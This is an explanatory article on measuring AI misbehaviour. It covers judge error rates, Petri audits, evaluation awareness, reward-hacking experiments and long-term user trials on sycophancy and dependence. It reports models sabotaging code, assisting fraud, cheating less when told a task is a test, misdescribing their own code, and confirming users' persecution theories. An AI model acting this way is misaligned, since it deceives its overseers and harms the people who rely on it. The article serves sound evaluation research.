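Even a fairly accurate judge can give misleading results about rare behaviour. Suppose a model flatters users in 100 of 10,000 conversations. A judge that catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the other conversations will flag 90 real cases and 495 false ones.

| Conversation | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains flattery | 90 | 10 | 100 |
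| Contains none | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged conversations (15%) contain flattery. The reported rate is 5.9%, almost six times the true rate of 1%. A model that never flattered anyone would have a reported rate of 5.0%, so the two models would look much the same.

If the judge catches a share s of the real cases and wrongly flags a share f of the others, researchers can correct the reported rate:

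True rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

Here that gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05), which is 1%. But the correction works only if the estimate of f is accurate. An estimate of 4% would give a true rate of 2.2%, and an estimate of 6% would give a rate below zero. A sample of 40 transcripts is far too small to estimate f this accurately, because two false alarms in 40 conversations without flattery would be consistent with an f anywhere from about 0.6% to 17%.

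Requiring two judges to agree would help if their errors were independent. They would both flag 81 real cases and about 25 false ones, so 77% of the conversations they both flagged would contain flattery. Requiring agreement would help less if the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

People can also check the flagged transcripts. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used Petri to find individual cases of models sabotaging code or assisting fraud, which people then read and confirmed. Human readers make mistakes too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), the researcher first dismissed an automatic grader's reports of cheating as false alarms because Claude Fable 5.2's explanations sounded honest, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own code.

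### Possible failures and actual frequency

Even with a perfect judge, Petri's scores would not measure how often users encounter a failure, because the auditor searches for failures and can try again. If a model flatters the café owner in 10% of independent attempts, an auditor that tries eight branches will get flattery at least once in 57% of audits (1 − 0.9⁸).

Anthropic acknowledges that the absolute scores depend on how many seed instructions could bring out a behaviour, a number that is largely arbitrary. It says the scores are for comparing models, and that a single confirmed failure is worth investigating however rare it is. Lynch and colleagues' case studies are therefore a good use of the tool. Bloom reports how often a behaviour appears in scenarios that a model wrote to bring it out, so an elicitation rate of 24% for flattery would not mean that a quarter of users with business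 plans get flattered.

Results also depend on the auditor's skill. When Gupta and colleagues tested for the quirk of growing excitement, the altered model and the ordinary one differed by only about 1 point with GPT-5 as auditor, compared with about 6 points with other auditors. Someone who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the altered model was nearly normal.

The auditor's settings can also change how models rank. In the tests of favouritism, the researchers ranked four Claude models under different settings and measured how closely the rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement among them. W was 0.66 when the researchers varied the number of example transcripts, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, and only 0.38 when they varied how much the auditor reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 showed the least favouritism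 in nearly every case, so its place in the ranking is dependable.

Longer conversations sometimes exposed fewer failures. Models favoured themselves less often when a conversation went beyond one turn, because they could withdraw a biased first answer.

Using several auditors, as *Petri 2.0* did, makes the results depend less on any one of them. But the auditors may all miss the same failure, so a confirmed failure is much stronger evidence than a test that finds none.

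### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". The simplest way to measure it is to have a judge look for replies or visible reasoning in which the model says it is being tested. By this measure, *Petri 2.0* found more evaluation awareness in Gemini 3 Pro than in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but far less than in recent Claude models.

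A model can also recognise a test without saying so. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal activity seems largely to distinguish tests from real use, but that the effect on behaviour had so far been modest. In a later system card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic uses internal activity to score each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

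cheema's main criticism is that these percentages don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. A model might avoid deception because it suspects a test, or act recklessly because it assumes nothing is real.

#### Making scenarios more realistic

*Petri 2.0* distinguishes two kinds of clue. Some are part of the scenario itself, such as a model's unusual access to private information, and removing them would change what the test measures. Others are avoidable, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a tool that returns inconsistent results.

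To remove the avoidable clues that a conversation was a test, Anthropic had another model check each of the auditor's messages before the tested model saw it, and request a rewrite if the message seemed unrealistic. The researchers also revised the seed instructions, adding specific names and places and making opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious. The median reduction in how often Claude models said they recognised a test was 37.2% with the message check, 21.7% with the revised instructions, and 47.3% with both.

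Rates of bad behaviour mostly stayed about the same, but several models took fewer unrequested actions. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that this was probably because some models had missed the less obvious opportunities to act. A lower score on a more realistic test can therefore mean that the test has become weaker.

Petri 3.0 offers an add-on called Dish, which tests a model inside the same software that its users have. Meridian Labs explains that this software supplies its own system prompt and tools, so the auditor has less to invent. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) tested a related approach in audits for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the literal requirements of a programming task but not its purpose. The researchers gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions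 and code. The audits' realism win rate, which measures how hard it is to distinguish an audit from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

That result suggests that the artificial details had little effect on cheating in those audits, though a newer model may react differently. In November 2026, peralice gave two Claude models a programming task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

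| Model | Took the shortcut, no notice | Took the shortcut, with notice |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The experiment took only a couple of days and tried one sentence in one kind of task. The sentence may also have reminded the model to behave well, which is different from the model recognising a test by itself. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary benchmark task that had exploitable flaws and no such notice. Its low rate of cheating in obvious traps is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary work.

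## Studies of real use over weeks and months

An audit or a simulated conversation usually ends within a few dozen turns, but some harms take much longer to develop. Suppose a student asks a chatbot to improve an essay every week for a term. Each reply may be accurate and do what the student asked, so a judge model could pass every conversation. The student may still end the term a worse writer. To find out, researchers have to test the student's writing without the chatbot and compare it with the writing of similar students who didn't use one.

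A single transcript also can't show dependence, or slow changes in someone's beliefs and relationships. A person who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend could produce the same transcript whether they are using it sensibly or have stopped talking to anyone else about such things.

### Three criticisms and three principles

*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls these effects interaction harms and makes three criticisms of current safety tests. Most tests score replies to single prompts, so they miss small effects that add up. They also assume that all users are alike, although people differ in expertise, language and state of mind, and models adapt to the person they seem to be talking to. Finally, the tests lack construct validity for these harms, meaning that they don't measure what they are supposed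 to. For example, a test can find manipulative wording in a reply, but only a study of users can show whether the wording changed anyone's decision.

The paper's first principle is to build realistic scenarios from what users want and how they work with the model. For example, someone might rely on an empathetic chatbot for mental-health support and put off seeing a professional, or might trust a biased judgment and discriminate against a job applicant. The second principle is to state how the model's behaviour is supposed to affect people, then measure that effect with questionnaires and records of what people do.

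The third principle is to match the form of human participation to the question. Controlled studies can establish causes but are expensive. Logs show real behaviour on a large scale but rarely its causes. Simulated users are an option when a study could hurt people, such as research on young people's attachment to chatbots.

### A protocol for one question

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new, warmer version of its chatbot makes people less likely to take personal problems to friends and family. The principles could lead to a trial like this:

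| Part of the trial | Choice |
|---|---|
| Participants | 1,308 adults who already ask chatbots for personal advice, with varied ages and first languages |
| Groups | Random assignment to the new version, the current version or no chatbot for personal advice |
| Scenario | People in the chatbot groups discuss their own problems at least three times a week |
| Duration | Eight weeks, with a follow-up four weeks later |
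| Main outcome | Whether people would take a new problem to a chatbot or to someone they know, on a 7-point scale |
| Other outcomes | Loneliness, time spent with others, a decision task without AI, and chatbot use after payments stop |
| Stopping rule for one person | If someone reports suicidal thoughts or a sharp fall in well-being, a clinician contacts them and their chatbot sessions end |
| Stopping rule for a group | An independent board checks every two weeks and closes a group if serious harm is clearly more common there (p < 0.001) |

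The threshold in the last row is strict because repeated checks give chance more opportunities to produce a false alarm. The number of participants comes from a standard formula for comparing two groups:

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / d)²

n is the number of people in each group, and d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The other two numbers correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If d is 0.2, each group needs 392 people, or 436 if a tenth of them drop out. Detecting a difference half that size would take four times as many people.

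A control group without a chatbot shows how much people would have changed anyway. In the one-week experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness gradually fell in both the chatbot group and the control group, perhaps because the daily check-ins made people feel cared for. If, for example, loneliness falls by 3 points with a chatbot and by 2 points without one, the chatbot's effect is 1 point.

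### ChatGPT for 28 days

In one of the first large trials of this kind, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or a free choice).

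Random assignment most clearly affected how long people talked. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice.

Voice users also ended the study slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users who had spent the same amount of time with it. The regression coefficients were −0.03 to −0.04 for loneliness and −0.07 to −0.11 for dependence. But random assignment only partly protects this comparison from bias, because the voices themselves changed how long people talked. Six minutes a day was typical in the engaging-voice group but unusually long in the text group, and text users who talked that long may differ from typical users in other ways.

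The study's most alarming result was that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less with other people. However, the study did not randomly assign how much people used it. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might both feel lonelier and chat more. To test whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to assign some people to five minutes a day and others to thirty.

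The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

### A month with a friendlier model

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly Llama-3.1-70B tried to form a relationship with its user. They did this by adding a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity. At positive settings the model joked, claimed personal experiences and showed interest in the user, while at negative settings it was cold and formal. The study had 2,028 British adults each talk to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss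 either personal matters or politics.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Over the month, people with the relationship-seeking versions were 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and at the end they were 6 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. The trial found no benefit to emotional or social health, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small average effects over four weeks.

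The relationship-seeking versions also raised people's belief that AI is actually conscious by 5 points. A separate study of 1,506 people who had only one session found no significant effect on this belief a month later.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their liking for the AI and their sadness at parting from it rose or fell. About 23% came to like it less but felt sadder at parting from it, which the researchers treat as a sign of developing dependence. That percentage means little by itself, because random drift in the ratings would put about a quarter of people in each of the four categories. The randomised comparison is better evidence, with about one more person showing this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one. The pattern is based on questionnaire answers and is not a diagnosis.

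Fixed-task benchmarks would have given little warning of these effects. The researchers ran the steered model on 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, and most scores stayed within 2% to 5% of the ordinary model's over the range of settings used in the trial. However, scores on a fixed test of sycophancy rose steadily as the model became more relationship-seeking. A fixed test can therefore detect a risky trait if someone knows to look for it, but it can't measure how people are affected by using a model with that trait for a month.

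### Flattery, friends and word games

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy in a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal topics with it every other day.

People with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral AI. They were also nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from close friends and family. But they spent no less time with other people, so if flattery does make people withdraw, three weeks was too short to show it. The difference in satisfaction is about 0.2 standard deviations, and the researchers had listed the measure as exploratory in advance, so the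 finding needs to be replicated. The study compared two kinds of AI, so it can't show whether people would have been more satisfied with no AI.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. A short preference test would therefore have favoured the style that lowered social satisfaction over three weeks.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, ran a smaller trial that assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on social health, loneliness or relationships. But by the formula above, a simple comparison of two groups this size would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, twice the effect in the sycophancy trial.

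People who saw Replika as more humanlike did report larger effects on their relationships. This is again a correlation, since the researchers couldn't assign people to see it that way. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot four weeks after the trial. Without the word games as a comparison, any continued use of Replika might have looked like a sign of addiction.

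### Testing what students keep

Measuring loss of skill requires testing people without the AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without AI, in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. The students then took tests without help, once immediately and again a week later.

Students with access to AI scored higher on the first test and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The gains lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. The experiment assigned access at random, but students seem to have chosen how to use the AI. Those who chose tutoring may have been more interested in the topic, so the comparison between the two uses is weaker evidence than the comparison between students with and without access. The experiment also covered only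 one assignment, so it can't show what happens to a student who uses AI for every essay.

### Studying conversations without reading them

Trials are too small to study rare events, and participants know that researchers are watching. Developers have millions of real conversations, but reading them would violate users' privacy. Anthropic addresses this with Clio, a tool since renamed Anthropic Insights, in which language models read the conversations and researchers see only summaries of large groups of them.

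Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to study 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. The analysis had four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones.
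2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of risk.
3. The same model wrote a short description of what had happened in each relevant conversation.
4. The software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without identifying anyone.

Severe potential to distort users' beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In one group of conversations, Claude had confirmed users' theories that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. In 0.048% of all conversations, there were signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% that a user had acted against their own values. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and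 later told Claude things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues consider the last two figures lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. But classifier errors could also make the figures too high. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated everything mild would be within one level of every rating except severe. As in the earlier example of rare flattery, even a low rate of false alarms could distort the results. Wrongly flagging one in a thousand harmless conversations would produce a rate above 0.076%.

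Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common over that year and received more positive ratings than average. Ratings were much lower when users had acted against their values, often because those users were expressing regret. The researchers don't know why potentially harmful conversations became more common. The rise might reflect new models, a change in who gives ratings, or people becoming more willing to confide in Claude.

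Clio examines each conversation separately, so it can't follow one person over several months. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, studies of several sessions with the same user, and randomised trials.

#### Letting outsiders ask the questions

In spring 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR use the tool for their own studies, and each team analysed roughly 250,000 conversations (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research*, 2026). The teams saw only categories and percentages. They were free to publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic, but the company could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people misuse Claude. Imperial College London audited the privacy protections.

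The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks (work that affects others or is hard to undo) in more than half of the conversations, which was more than earlier research had suggested.

The privacy protections also made mistakes hard to find, because a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories and nobody can read the originals to check. The outside teams therefore tried their questions first on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than the Claude data, and some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude data. Anthropic describes the pilot as slow and expensive and has not decided how far to expand it.

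### Logs, A/B tests and staged release

Developers can also learn from A/B tests, like the one OpenAI ran before its GPT-4o update, and from staged releases, in which they give a new version to a small share of users first and expand only if nothing goes wrong.

| Method | Can detect | Often misses | Who has the data | When it finds harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Rare problems that are visible in the text | Causes, and what users do elsewhere | The developer, and outsiders by agreement | After users' exposure |
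| A/B test | Effects of a version on anything the developer measures | Slow effects, and anything not measured | The developer | After the test group's exposure |
| Staged release | Obvious failures, before most users meet them | Slow effects, and subtle ones if the first users are unusual | The developer, although early users can report problems publicly | After the first users' exposure |
| Long trial | Effects on skills, beliefs and relationships | Rare harms, and effects slower than the trial | The researchers | During or after exposure, with consent and safeguards |

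Suppose an update doubled the rate of severe potential for distorted beliefs from 0.076% to 0.152% of conversations. An A/B test would need about 31,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, assuming independent conversations and a perfect classifier. Sharma and colleagues use 100 million conversations a day as an example of a large chatbot's traffic. A staged release to 1% of that traffic would produce 31,000 conversations in less than an hour. If the developer withdrew the update after a day, it would have caused about 760 additional severe cases, compared with 76,000 if it had been released to everyone for that day. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial, one conversation per person per day would have produced only about 21 severe cases at the original 0.076% rate, spread over nine conditions.

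A short test can't reveal an effect that takes weeks to develop, however many people take part. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o reached all its users within two days. In the trial of relationship-seeking AI, a comparison after the first session would have measured the warmer versions when they were most appealing and missed how much their appeal later faded.

A developer could keep a small, randomly chosen group on the old version of a chatbot for several months and, with users' consent, survey both groups. Usage figures alone would be ambiguous, since people may return every day because the chatbot is useful or because they have come to depend on it.

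### Cost, ethics and models that are soon replaced

Long trials are expensive. Guingrich and Graziano paid participants $20 an hour. At that rate, if each person spent ten hours on the eight-week protocol above, paying them would cost about $260,000, before staff and software. The HELM team spent $38,000 on commercial models. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues propose shared protocols and platforms for recruiting people and collecting data, since many studies need the same tools. Most existing platforms support only single sessions. Governments can also contribute. Researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute worked on both the relationship-seeking and sycophancy trials.

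Another objection is that it may be wrong to expose people to a chatbot to find out whether it harms them. Kirk and colleagues had approval from an ethics committee, gave participants a button in every conversation for reporting harm, and provided advice on relationships with AI at the end. Participants used the button only for technical problems. That is reassuring about the general population but not about people in crisis, whom a trial might have to exclude even though they may be at the greatest risk. Researchers could test whether heavy use causes loneliness without adding to anyone's exposure by randomly assigning some heavy users to cut down. They would still need to support people who found cutting down distressing.

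Models also change before researchers can finish studying them. Kirk and colleagues partly avoided this problem by studying a trait instead of a particular model. They scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10, and the scores rose by almost a point a year. The typical 2025 model fell between the ordinary Llama and the moderately relationship-seeking version that produced the most attachment. When a new model comes out, a developer can measure the same trait in an afternoon and use the trial to estimate the risk.

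Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues recommend the same approach more generally. Once an experiment has linked a behaviour to its effect on people, researchers can use an inexpensive fixed test for that behaviour as a warning sign of the effect. The link may weaken as models and users change, so they would have to repeat the experiment from time to time.
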